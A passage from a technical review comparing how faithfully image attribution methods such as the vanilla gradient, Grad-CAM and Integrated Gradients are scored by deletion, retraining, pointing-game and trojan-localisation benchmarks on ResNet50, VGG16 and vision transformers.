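The sizes of these scores can't be compared directly across papers. Muzellec and colleagues gave the vanilla gradient 0.18 on ResNet50, nearly nine times as much. They replaced the removed pixels with zeros, while Murphy and Shrestha used a blurred copy of the image. Murphy and Shrestha also summed the signed values of the three colour channels before ranking the pixels, so a pixel with a strong response to colour can end up near zero.

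They also ran Sensitivity-n, the correlation test that removes random sets of pixels. The vanilla gradient scored −0.004 on ResNet-50, with a margin of error just as large, and Reveal-IG scored 0.080. For the gradient, this is what the arithmetic suggests. If removing a pixel changes its value from $x_i$ to $b_i$, the drop in the logit is, to a first approximation,

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus R}) \approx \sum_{i \in R} (x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

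for a set $R$ of removed pixels. The vanilla gradient leaves out the factor $x_i - b_i$, whose sign differs from pixel to pixel, so the sum of the gradients says little about the drop.

### Damaged images

A photograph with a third of its pixels replaced with grey is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the network may have relied on the deleted pixels, or it may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar kind of image.

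Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, measured how much training on incomplete images reduces the accuracy lost when a patch is deleted. They divided ImageNet photographs into 16 patches and deleted the patch whose removal hurt the prediction most. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.1 to 41.9 per cent. They then fine-tuned the network on the same training photographs, with one random patch missing from half of them. Accuracy on intact photographs hardly changed, at 76.9 per cent, but accuracy with the worst patch missing rose to 54.0 per cent, which reduced the loss from 34 points to 23.

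About a third of the original loss therefore disappeared after the network was fine-tuned on images with missing patches. Some of this reduction may reflect a real change in what the network relies on, because fine-tuning rewards using evidence from more than one part of the image. The result is also for a single missing patch, while deletion curves often continue until most of the image is gone. In AttributionLab, deletion tests also agreed less well with the known answer when the network had extra channels that responded to unfamiliar colours.

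Gevaert and colleagues deleted at most 15 per cent of the pixels to limit the damage, and tried three ways of filling the gaps: the average colour of the data set, a blurred copy, and random values. On ImageNet, deletion scores with the average colour had a correlation of 0.87 with those from blurring and 0.85 with those from random values. For insertion, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.54. Random values probably make so much more difference there because an insertion test starts from an image that consists entirely of filling.

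The two tests can even contradict each other. Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, ranked six methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using an ordinary ResNet18, one trained on noisy images, and a Bayesian version that works with probability distributions over its weights. They replaced up to 45 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, or restored up to 45 per cent. Each cell gives the rank for deletion, then the rank for insertion:

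| Method | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 5, 2 | 6, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4, 4 | 1, 5 | 3, 6 |
| SmoothGrad | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Input×Gradient | 3, 5 | 4, 3 | 5, 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1, 6 | 2, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 6, 1 | 5, 1 | 6, 1 |

The rank correlations between the two tests are −0.83, −0.89 and −0.71. On the ordinary network, Grad-CAM was the only method that did worse than random noise on deletion and the only one that did better on insertion.

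Nielsen and colleagues blame the damage to the images, and Grad-CAM's results fit that explanation. Deleting scattered pixels fills the picture with speckle, which can ruin the prediction even if little information is lost, whereas deleting one connected area leaves the rest of the picture clean. The effect is reversed for insertion, because a connected area on a blank background is easier to recognise than scattered dots. A map's scores would then depend on its texture as well as its content, and texture would affect the two tests in opposite directions. This can't explain all the results, since random noise is as scattered as any map. The tests also cover different parts of the map. Restoring the top 45 per cent of the pixels is the same as deleting the bottom 55 per cent, so a short insertion curve never includes images that are missing only a few important pixels.

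### Retraining after removal

If the trouble is that the network has never met damaged images, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) did this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their procedure, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image with the average colour.
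3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If a map is good, removing the pixels with the highest scores should lower accuracy faster than removing the same share at random. Hooker and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Vanilla gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients did no better than random removal. Squaring the gradients before averaging them over noisy copies of the image helped. The vanilla gradient result agrees with a retraining test on CIFAR-10 by Kim, Seo and colleagues.

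This result doesn't show that the maps are wrong, because the retrained network isn't the one they explain. Suppose a network recognises huskies by their faces, although a sledge in the background would identify them equally well. A correct map marks the faces. ROAR removes them, the new network learns to use the sledges, and accuracy stays the same. The correct map then looks no better than a random one. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their own benchmark for this reason. They argue that it tests whether a map finds informative parts of the data rather than what a particular network uses.

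The masks themselves can also give away the class. If a map marks the outline of every object and ROAR paints the marked pixels grey, the result is a grey drawing of the object, and the new network can learn to read it. Hesse and colleagues describe the problem with mutual information. For a class $C$ and a mask $M$,

$$I(C; M) = H(M) - H(M \mid C)$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If knowing the class makes the mask easier to predict, the mask contains information about the class, and painting over pixels adds information as well as removing it.

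This especially weakens the ROAR result for guided backpropagation, because its maps are close to outline drawings. The vanilla gradient's scattered masks probably reveal less about an object's shape, but a new network can often work out a missing pixel from its neighbours. In both cases, accuracy can stay high even though the marked pixels mattered to the original network.

### Features that leak from other images

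Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed ROAR so that it compares two halves of the same ranking. Their measure, DiffROAR, trains one network on images that keep only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on images that keep only those with the smallest:

$$\mathrm{DiffROAR} = \text{accuracy with the top pixels} - \text{accuracy with the bottom pixels}$$

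A random ranking scores about zero. The same share of every image is missing in both cases, so the general effect of missing pixels largely cancels out, though a mask that reveals the class could still help one case more than the other.

On image classification benchmarks, gradients from ordinary networks often did no better than a random ranking, while those from adversarially trained networks did much better. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to harm the prediction as much as possible, and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway.

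To find out why, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative part of each image is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten digit and the other a pattern that carries no information about the class. The digit is equally likely to be in either position. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also marks places where the useful feature appears in other images. When the digit was always in the top block, the gradients highlighted only that block.

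For example, suppose each block is a single number, 1 if it contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is $S = x_1 + x_2$, so the network detects the feature in either position. For the input $(1, 0)$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$, which marks the empty block as strongly as the full one. This correctly measures sensitivity, because a feature in the second block would raise the score, but it is wrong as an explanation of why this input scored 1. Input×Gradient correctly gives $(1, 0)$, but it would be wrong if the empty block contained some other pattern.

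The example also suggests why adversarial training helps. Suppose an adversary may lower each number by 0.2. The score of the first network then falls by 0.4, because both blocks respond. Now take

$$S = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5)$$

For the input $(1, 0)$, this score falls only from 0.5 to 0.3, and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. Adversarial training favours a network that ignores small changes in an empty block, because such a network is harder to attack. Its gradient marks only the block with the feature.

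This is the most useful of the retraining results for interpreting vanilla gradients because it identifies a cause. BlockMNIST doesn't depend on retraining, so the objections to ROAR don't apply to it. The same cause should affect photographs, where a dog's head can be almost anywhere in the frame. But the remedy requires training a different network, and the better maps explain that network, not the original one. Not every kind of robustness helps, either. Nielsen and colleagues compared ordinary networks with noise-trained and Bayesian ones and found no general trend towards better maps.

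### One patch at a time

Hesse and colleagues wanted a test without unfamiliar images and without leaks. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) divides each image into 16 patches, which are 56 pixels wide in a standard photograph, and deletes one patch at a time. For each patch, they record the drop in the logit and add up the attribution scores inside it. The result is the rank correlation between the two lists, averaged over the full ImageNet evaluation set:

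$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle A(x_n)_{p_m}\big\rangle,\ \big\langle S_{t_n}(x_n) - S_{t_n}(x_n^{p_m})\big\rangle\Big)$$

Here $A(x_n)_{p_m}$ is the total attribution in patch $m$ of image $n$, $x_n^{p_m}$ is the image without that patch, $t_n$ is the correct class, and $r$ is Spearman's correlation over the 16 patches.

Before the test, they fine-tune the network once, with the random missing patches described above. In both training and testing, each image is missing at most one patch. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or its class, so $H(M \mid C) = H(M)$ and the mask carries no information about the class. Every attribution method also explains the same network, unlike in ROAR.

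Fine-tuning could still have changed the network so much that the results no longer apply to the original. Hesse and colleagues checked this by comparing the probabilities that the networks assigned to the correct class. These probabilities differed by 0.049 on average between the original and the fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

The study covers 23 methods, 19 of which run on the plain ResNet-50. Of the other four, two are separate networks with built-in explanations and two work only on vision transformers. The 19 include the vanilla gradient, in the form of absolute values, but not guided backpropagation. The table compares IDSDS with three other tests from the same paper: a deletion curve with 32 steps, the same single-patch test as IDSDS but without fine-tuning, and FunnyBirds, which deletes body parts from computer-generated birds. Higher scores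 are better in all of them.

| Method | Deletion curve | Single patch, no fine-tuning | IDSDS | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, uniform random baseline | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.562 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.587 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.576 |
| Vanilla gradient, absolute | 0.196 | 0.183 | 0.127 | 0.517 |
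| Input×Gradient, absolute | 0.242 | 0.146 | 0.103 | 0.506 |
| Input×Gradient, signed | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.545 |
| Rank of the vanilla gradient among 19 | 16 | 10 | 8 | 15 |

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of uniform random values scores highest on IDSDS, just ahead of Grad-CAM. Hesse and colleagues report that Grad-CAM and its relatives score highest on the deletion curve and the single-patch test without fine-tuning, both of which use unfamiliar images. Fine-tuning lowers Grad-CAM's score from 0.342 to 0.236 and the vanilla gradient's score by almost the same proportion. Grad-CAM's drop could mean that unfamiliar images favour coarse methods, but fine-tuning does little for the vanilla gradient relative to Grad-CAM.

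The number of deletions matters more in the comparison with RISE. On the deletion curve, RISE scores more than twice as high as the vanilla gradient. With a single missing patch, the two score almost the same, with or without fine-tuning. So RISE's large lead in the 2026 insertion and deletion scores may reflect how the model treats images with many missing regions more than how it treats the original photograph.

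The vanilla gradient scores 0.127, the highest of the seven maps that use absolute or squared values. Another of the seven, Integrated Gradients combined with squared SmoothGrad, scores only 0.075, although this variant did well in ROAR. Still, 0.127 is a weak correlation, and speckle can't be the main reason, because each patch total sums 3,136 pixels. The correlation is weak partly because these maps discard the sign. Suppose deleting four patches lowers the logit by 3, 1, 0 and −2, so that the last patch counts against the class. A map with exactly these patch totals scores 1. Taking absolute values changes the totals to 3, 1, 0 and 2, and the correlation falls to 0.4.

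The other part is the size of the change. Deletion sets pixels to zero, and Input×Gradient is the linear prediction of the effect, yet it scores only 0.070. ResNet-50 is evidently so far from linear over a change as large as a missing 56-pixel patch that its gradient at the original image predicts the effect poorly.

Earlier studies found that absolute values work better than signed ones, and Hesse and colleagues found the same on the deletion curve. But those curves use a single map, made from the intact image, for every deletion. When they computed a new map after each deletion, signed Input×Gradient and both signed versions of Integrated Gradients ranked highest. They suggest that the sign of a score matters most for small changes to the image, and its size for larger ones.

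The scores also need care because IDSDS treats the effect of covering one patch as the truth, so occlusion with the same 16 patches would score 1 by definition. The test can't check detail inside a patch, and with 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06. It therefore gives almost no support for the fine detail in pixel-level maps, though it has hardly tested that detail. IDSDS also measures the drop in the logit, which can change without changing the probabilities if the same function is added to every class score.

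The choice of network affects scores at least as much as the choice of attribution method. Methods scored higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50 and lower on ViT-B/16, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. Scores fell in deeper ResNets and, for most methods, in wider ones. Removing batch normalisation raised scores for every method tested, and removing the remaining bias terms raised nearly all of the scores further. Explaining logits worked better than explaining probabilities for almost every method.

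BagNet-33, one of the two networks with built-in explanations, scored 0.797. It classifies an image by combining evidence from small patches, so deleting a patch removes roughly the evidence that the map assigns to it. This shows that high scores are possible, at least for a network this simple. But BagNet-33 was less accurate than ResNet-50, at 68.4 per cent after fine-tuning against 76.9. Across all the networks, the best IDSDS score tended to fall as accuracy rose.

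### Small changes instead of deletions

Because deletion and insertion contradicted each other, Nielsen and colleagues proposed a test that removes nothing. EvalAttAI adds a faint copy of the attribution map $a$ to the image, over and over:

$$x_{s+1} = x_s + \varepsilon a, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1$$

The faster accuracy falls, the more faithful the map is supposed to be. Nielsen and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of small medical images (colon tissue, skin and blood cells), with the same three kinds of network as before. Only the vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad consistently beat a map of random noise. On CIFAR-10, guided backpropagation came fifth of six on the ordinary network and third on the other two. Nielsen and colleagues recommend the vanilla gradient as the primary attribution method. They say its success is expected because it works directly on the network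 without modifications.

It is expected for a stronger reason too. For a small step, the change in the score is

$$S_c(x + \varepsilon a) - S_c(x) \approx \varepsilon\, a \cdot \nabla S_c(x)$$

Among all maps $a$ of the same length, the one that points along the gradient makes this change largest. The vanilla gradient therefore wins by definition, whatever the network has learned. In the worked example with input $(3, 1)$, a step of length 0.1 in the direction of each map changes the score as follows:

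| Map | Direction | Change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | (−1, −3) | 0.32 |
| Input×Gradient | (−3, −3) | 0.28 |
| Occlusion with zeros | (−7, −3) | 0.21 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, −1) | 0.14 |

Occlusion comes third, although it reports exactly what happens when an input disappears. A test of removal would put it first.

All four changes in the table are positive, which raises the question of which gradient the experiment used. Adding the gradient of a class score to the image should make the class more likely, at least at first, but under EvalAttAI, accuracy is supposed to fall. It would fall if the map were the gradient of the training loss, which points away from the correct class. Nielsen and colleagues define attributions as gradients of the class score, but they also write that gradient methods derive from the loss. They programmed the vanilla gradient and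 SmoothGrad themselves and took the other four methods from the Captum library. If their own code used the loss and Captum used the class score, adding the maps would shift the class score in opposite directions, and the comparison would be meaningless.

The formula also doesn't fix the scale of the attributions. Doubling every attribution leaves the ranking of the pixels unchanged but doubles the disturbance to the image. Grad-CAM came last on all three CIFAR-10 networks, but it used the first convolutional layer instead of the last, so the result doesn't apply to its normal form.

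Infidelity, one of the metrics in Gevaert and colleagues' benchmark, shows more generally how the size of the change decides the winner. It subtracts some perturbation $I$ from the image and compares the actual change in the output with the change that the map $e$ predicts. Apart from a scaling factor, the error is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I \cdot e - (S_c(x) - S_c(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

For tiny random perturbations, which test sensitivity, the error is smallest when $e$ is the vanilla gradient. If $I$ instead removes whole squares, the error measures how well the map predicts the effect of covering them, as in occlusion. Both choices are valid because they test different properties.

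### Which metric, and for which images

Gevaert and colleagues compared 13 metrics using 14 attribution methods, including the vanilla gradient and guided backpropagation, on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight data sets. Most correlations between different metrics were low, and they concluded that the metrics probably measure different properties of a map.

They calculated each correlation across images for one attribution method at a time, then averaged over the methods. A low correlation therefore means that two metrics differ on which images a method explains well, though they could still rank the methods the same way overall. Comparing every method with random scores gives more direct evidence about the overall ranking. On ImageNet and two other collections of full-size photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected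 Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients with many baselines) did well on others. Gevaert and colleagues suspect that the results split this way because the first two methods give coarse maps and the other three give fine-grained ones.

IROF, a deletion test that removes whole regions of similar pixels, shows how this could happen. A method that finds the few pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's output can do well on ordinary deletion tests and badly on IROF, while a method that finds the right regions can do the opposite.

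On some data sets, the vanilla gradient or Input×Gradient did nearly as well as methods that need many times more computation. On small greyscale images such as MNIST, most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric, so success there is weak evidence that a method works on photographs.

The ranking of the methods also changed from image to image, most of all for the insertion metric. DeepSHAP beat the closely related DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of ImageNet images for most metrics, but on MNIST it lost on most images for almost every metric. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend running a small pilot study with the network and images in question, and keeping only the metrics that rank the methods consistently and don't duplicate one another. They also suggest an edge detector as an alternative baseline to random scores, which would be a harder test for guided backpropagation.

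## ResNet50 and other architectures where the ranking changes

Many benchmarks rank fine-grained methods below coarse ones. The benchmarks below that compare ResNet50 with other networks don't support the claim that the vanilla gradient generally matches or beats coarse methods on ResNet50, though a few isolated scores fit it. The closest match to the claim is a side remark about a metric that its own authors rejected.

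### Trojans in three networks

Casper and colleagues found the vanilla gradient surprisingly good at locating trojan triggers, so a trojan test is an obvious place to look for changes in the ranking. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) ran an earlier trojan test on VGG16, ResNet50 and AlexNet in *What Do You See?*. They trained 36 trojaned networks, twelve per architecture, and varied the trigger's size, colour, shape, texture and position. In one example, a yellow square in the corner makes the network classify any photograph as a tench.

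Each map's score is the intersection over union between the trigger and the smallest rectangle around all the edges that an edge detector finds in the map. This is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. The table gives the average over the twelve networks of each type. Feature ablation is a coarse method that alters groups of pixels together.

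| Method | VGG16 | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Feature ablation | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The vanilla gradient does worst on ResNet50, where it outscores only Grad-CAM, and it has the highest average of all seven methods on AlexNet. This is nearly the opposite of the claimed exception. Coarse methods don't lead overall either.

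One of the twelve ResNet50 networks does fit the claim. With a 60-by-60-pixel trigger in the corner, the vanilla gradient scored 0.64, Grad-CAM 0.74 and occlusion 0.54, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM both scored 0.29. But with a 40-by-40-pixel trigger in the same corner, the vanilla gradient fell to 0.20 and guided backpropagation rose to 0.74. Lin and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so chance differences in training could explain these changes.

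Some settings may also be based on very few images. The test takes a sample of 100 photographs and uses only those in which the trigger works. For the ResNet50 with triggers of different shapes in random positions, the published recovery rates (explained below) are 0.14, 0.43, 0.86 and 1.00. These are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven photographs were used.

The rectangle affects the ranking too. If a map marks a 40-by-40 trigger perfectly but has one stray edge 40 pixels further along the diagonal, the rectangle grows to 80 by 80 and the score drops to 0.25. Grad-CAM instead scores lower on small triggers because its smallest blob is larger than they are. A 50-by-50 rectangle around a 20-by-20 trigger scores 400/2,500 = 0.16, the same as Grad-CAM's score for the 20-by-20 corner trigger on ResNet50.

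A second measure, the recovery rate, is how often the network returns to the correct class when everything inside the rectangle is replaced with the original photograph. It favours large rectangles. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM averages 0.89 and the vanilla gradient 0.73. On VGG16, the order is reversed, with the vanilla gradient at 0.74 and Grad-CAM at 0.56.

### VGG16 and ResNet50 on ordinary photographs

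Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, compared the two networks without trojans. They used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box around the object covers less than a third of the image. For a box of $n$ pixels, the score is the share of the $n$ highest-scoring pixels that lie inside it. They also ran a deletion test on 8-by-8-pixel tiles. They removed the highest-scoring tiles first in one run and the lowest-scoring first in the other, then measured the area between the two curves.

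The vanilla gradient appears twice, as "gradient" and "saliency". "Saliency" follows Simonyan and colleagues, who took absolute values, and "gradient" is probably the signed version.

| Method | Box, VGG16 | Box, ResNet50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient | 0.276 | 0.259 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Saliency | 0.393 | 0.363 | 0.326 | 0.287 |
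| Guided backpropagation | 0.373 | 0.388 | 0.460 | 0.491 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.399 | 0.439 | 0.438 | 0.485 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.399 | 0.465 | 0.510 | 0.536 |
| Occlusion, 14-by-14 patches | 0.358 | 0.341 | 0.402 | 0.228 |

On VGG16, the absolute gradient almost matches Grad-CAM on the box test. On ResNet50, the gap widens to 0.10 because the gradient gets worse and Grad-CAM gets better. The gradient beats occlusion on ResNet50 in both tests, but guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad beat occlusion by more.

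Schulz and colleagues also considered another way of scoring the same boxes, which divides the attribution inside the box by the attribution in the whole image. Basic gradient maps came out best on ResNet50 with this metric, but they rejected it because a few pixels with extreme scores can dominate the sum. Suppose a map has 1,000 pixels, 200 of them in the box. One pixel in the box scores 1,000 and every other pixel scores 1. The box then holds 60 per cent of the attribution, although 999 of the pixels contain no information about location.

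The average would be high only if extreme pixels often fell inside the box, so the result may reflect some real signal. But if the maps included negative scores, the ratio would be unreliable. A total of +5 inside the box and −4 outside gives a ratio of 5 / (5 − 4) = 5, while a perfect map without negative scores gets only 1. On the box test in the table, the "gradient" version ranks last on ResNet50 apart from random scores. If those are the same maps, changing the metric moved them from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

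A pointing game on two other collections of photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO, gives the same picture as the table. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) reports these hit rates in per cent:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Vanilla gradient | 76.3 | 72.3 | 37.7 | 35.0 |
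| Guided backpropagation | 75.9 | 77.2 | 39.1 | 42.1 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |

With ResNet50 on VOC, the vanilla gradient scores less than three points above a method that always picks the centre of the image. Guided backpropagation improves slightly on ResNet50 in both studies, so it would be a better candidate for an exception than the vanilla gradient, though it still trails Grad-CAM.

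Two studies with planted features reported good results for the vanilla gradient, but neither shows that those results depend on using ResNet50. Casper and colleagues also tested a VGG19, and Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark had no second architecture for comparison.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The broadest recent comparison is *Does Explainability Transfer?* by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026). They tested 13 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet-S photographs, using ResNet-50 and seven networks with attention, which lets each part of an image take in information from other parts. For vanilla gradients, they used the absolute value of the gradient. They didn't test guided backpropagation.

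Their pointing game uses boxes around the objects, and the boxes are so large that a random pixel lands inside one 61 per cent of the time. Their energy-based score uses the object's exact outline, and a random map gets 0.18.

| Network | Pointing game: vanilla gradient | Pointing game: Grad-CAM | Pointing game: occlusion | Energy-based: vanilla gradient | Energy-based: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
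| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

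The exception does not appear on ResNet-50, where the vanilla gradient ties with RISE for last place among the eleven methods that work on this network. Its maps still contain a fair amount of signal. Their energy-based score of 0.44 means that, for an object covering 18 per cent of the image, the average gradient is about 3.6 times as large on the object as elsewhere, compared with about 2 times for ViT-B/16. The vanilla gradient does better on ResNet-50 than on most of the transformers, but so do most other methods.

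VarGrad, a fine-grained method that measures how much each pixel's gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, matches Grad-CAM's energy-based score of 0.58 on ResNet-50. Part of its advantage may come from the squaring used to compute a variance. If the scores are 2 on the object and 1 elsewhere, the object's share of the total is 0.31, and squaring every score raises it to 0.47 without changing the order of the pixels.

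The vanilla gradient overtakes Grad-CAM on the two EfficientViT networks, mainly because Grad-CAM fails there. On EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM points to the object less often than a random pixel would. These networks use linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and needs less computation. Nishankar and colleagues found that EfficientViT's final feature maps were much flatter than Swin-B's, though they measured this on only 20 images. Grad-CAM gets its spatial pattern from those maps, so flatter maps give it less spatial information. Occlusion, a coarse method that doesn't depend on the maps, beats the vanilla gradient on all eight networks, so fine-grained methods don't overtake coarse ones in general on EfficientViT.

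All 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02, as are ten of the eleven for EfficientViT-B2. This would be very unlikely with 1,000 images but certain with 50. A score of 0.66 from 50 images has a standard error of nearly 0.07, so the gap of 0.11 on EfficientViT-B2 could be chance. The energy-based scores don't have this pattern and also show the reversal, so they are better evidence for it.

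Nishankar and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of networks and found an average of 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Hesse and colleagues found that rankings stayed fairly stable even though scores fell from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but they used a different metric and no networks with linear attention. The pointing game also exaggerates the instability, because eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50 and tiny differences decide their ranks.

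One of the study's faithfulness tests removes pixels in small groups and compares the effect with their attribution. The vanilla gradient ranks first in this test on Swin-B, PVT-v2, MaxViT-S and EfficientViT-B2. On ResNet-50 it scores 0.138, the highest of the fine-grained methods but below Grad-CAM (0.229), RISE (0.170) and occlusion (0.160). The test didn't reliably separate the methods after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.055), and several methods' scores changed sign from one network to another.

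Nishankar and colleagues report results from a single random seed. That matters for methods that sample at random, such as SmoothGrad, VarGrad and RISE, but not for the vanilla gradient or Grad-CAM, which give the same map every time. The study also includes only one trained network of each type, which is a more serious limit for comparing architectures. The networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so differences in size could explain some of the results.

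### How ResNet50's structure could affect its gradients

ResNet50 begins with a 7-by-7 convolution and a max-pooling step, each of which halves the width and height of its input. It then has 16 blocks of three convolutions each, with batch normalisation after every convolution and a skip connection around every block. Three of the blocks halve the width and height again. Average pooling reduces each final 7-by-7 feature map to one number, and a single fully connected layer turns these numbers into logits. VGG16 has 13 plain convolutions, five max-pooling steps and three fully connected layers.

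The most plausible reason the vanilla gradient does relatively badly on ResNet50 is average pooling. As in the grid tests, pooling makes the gradient the same at every position of the last feature maps, so it can vary by position only in earlier layers, mainly because different ReLUs are active at different positions. In VGG16, the gradient already varies by position at the last feature maps.

The same design does not hurt Grad-CAM. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) trained ResNet-50 classifiers to keep their attributions on the object. Grad-CAM gave almost the same results as Input×Gradient at the final layer, as expected, since the two maps differ only in whether negative values are set to zero.

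This account predicts that Grad-CAM should gain on the vanilla gradient between VGG16 and ResNet50, and it does in three studies:

| Measure | Grad-CAM's lead on VGG16 | Grad-CAM's lead on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Top pixels inside the box | 0.006 | 0.102 |
| Pointing game on VOC, in points | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| Pointing game on COCO, in points | 16.5 | 22.3 |
| Recovery rate for trojans | −0.18 | 0.16 |

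The results fit the prediction, but the pooling explanation is still conjecture. The two networks also differ in other ways, and none of these studies changed only the pooling.

**Skip connections** could help. If a block computes $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + F(x))$ and $R$ is the backward signal at its output, the signal at its input is

$$R' + J_F^T R', \qquad R' = R \cdot \mathbf{1}(x + F(x) > 0)$$

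where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. The first term bypasses the block's convolutions, and Balduzzi and colleagues showed that such bypasses slow the shattering of gradients in untrained networks. If this carries over to trained networks, ResNet50's gradients should be less noisy than those of an equally deep network without skip connections. VGG16 is much shallower, though, so it may not need the help. No experiment has isolated the effect of skip connections on how attribution methods rank.

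Strides probably harm the vanilla gradient. Muzellec and colleagues showed that strides and max-pooling add high frequencies to the gradient, but VGG16 has max-pooling too. ResNet50 may have an additional problem, because in its original design both the convolutions and the skip connection of a downsampling block begin with a 1-by-1 filter with a stride of two. Three quarters of the positions entering the block then receive no gradient. A common later version moves the stride to the 3-by-3 convolution, which covers every position. The pointing-game networks came from an older software library and may have kept the original design. If so, the missing gradients could explain part of the vanilla gradient's decline.

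Related methods also show traces of the strides. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which searches for the pixels that a prediction needs, found a grid-like pattern on ResNet50 and pronounced edges on VGG16. When Schulz and colleagues optimised a mask in an early layer of ResNet50, they also found a grid, which they removed by smoothing. Neither result shows how the grid affects the vanilla gradient's benchmark scores.

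**Batch normalisation** has the best experimental support as a cause of lower scores, because Hesse and colleagues removed it and every method they tested improved. After training, it only multiplies each feature by a constant and adds another:

$$z \mapsto \gamma\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Building these constants into the preceding convolution would not change the network's output or its vanilla gradient. Any effect on the vanilla gradient must therefore come from the weights the network learns when trained with batch normalisation. Input×Gradient also omits the contribution of the additive constants, which are biases.

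Input×Gradient scores on pet photographs fit this too. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the difference between insertion and deletion scores was 0.41 on VGG16, 0.24 on ResNet18 and 0.23 on InceptionV3. InceptionV3 has batch normalisation and average pooling but no skip connections, so skip connections can't be the only reason for the lower scores. Three networks are too few to tell which of the other differences matters.

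### Weights, outputs and colour channels

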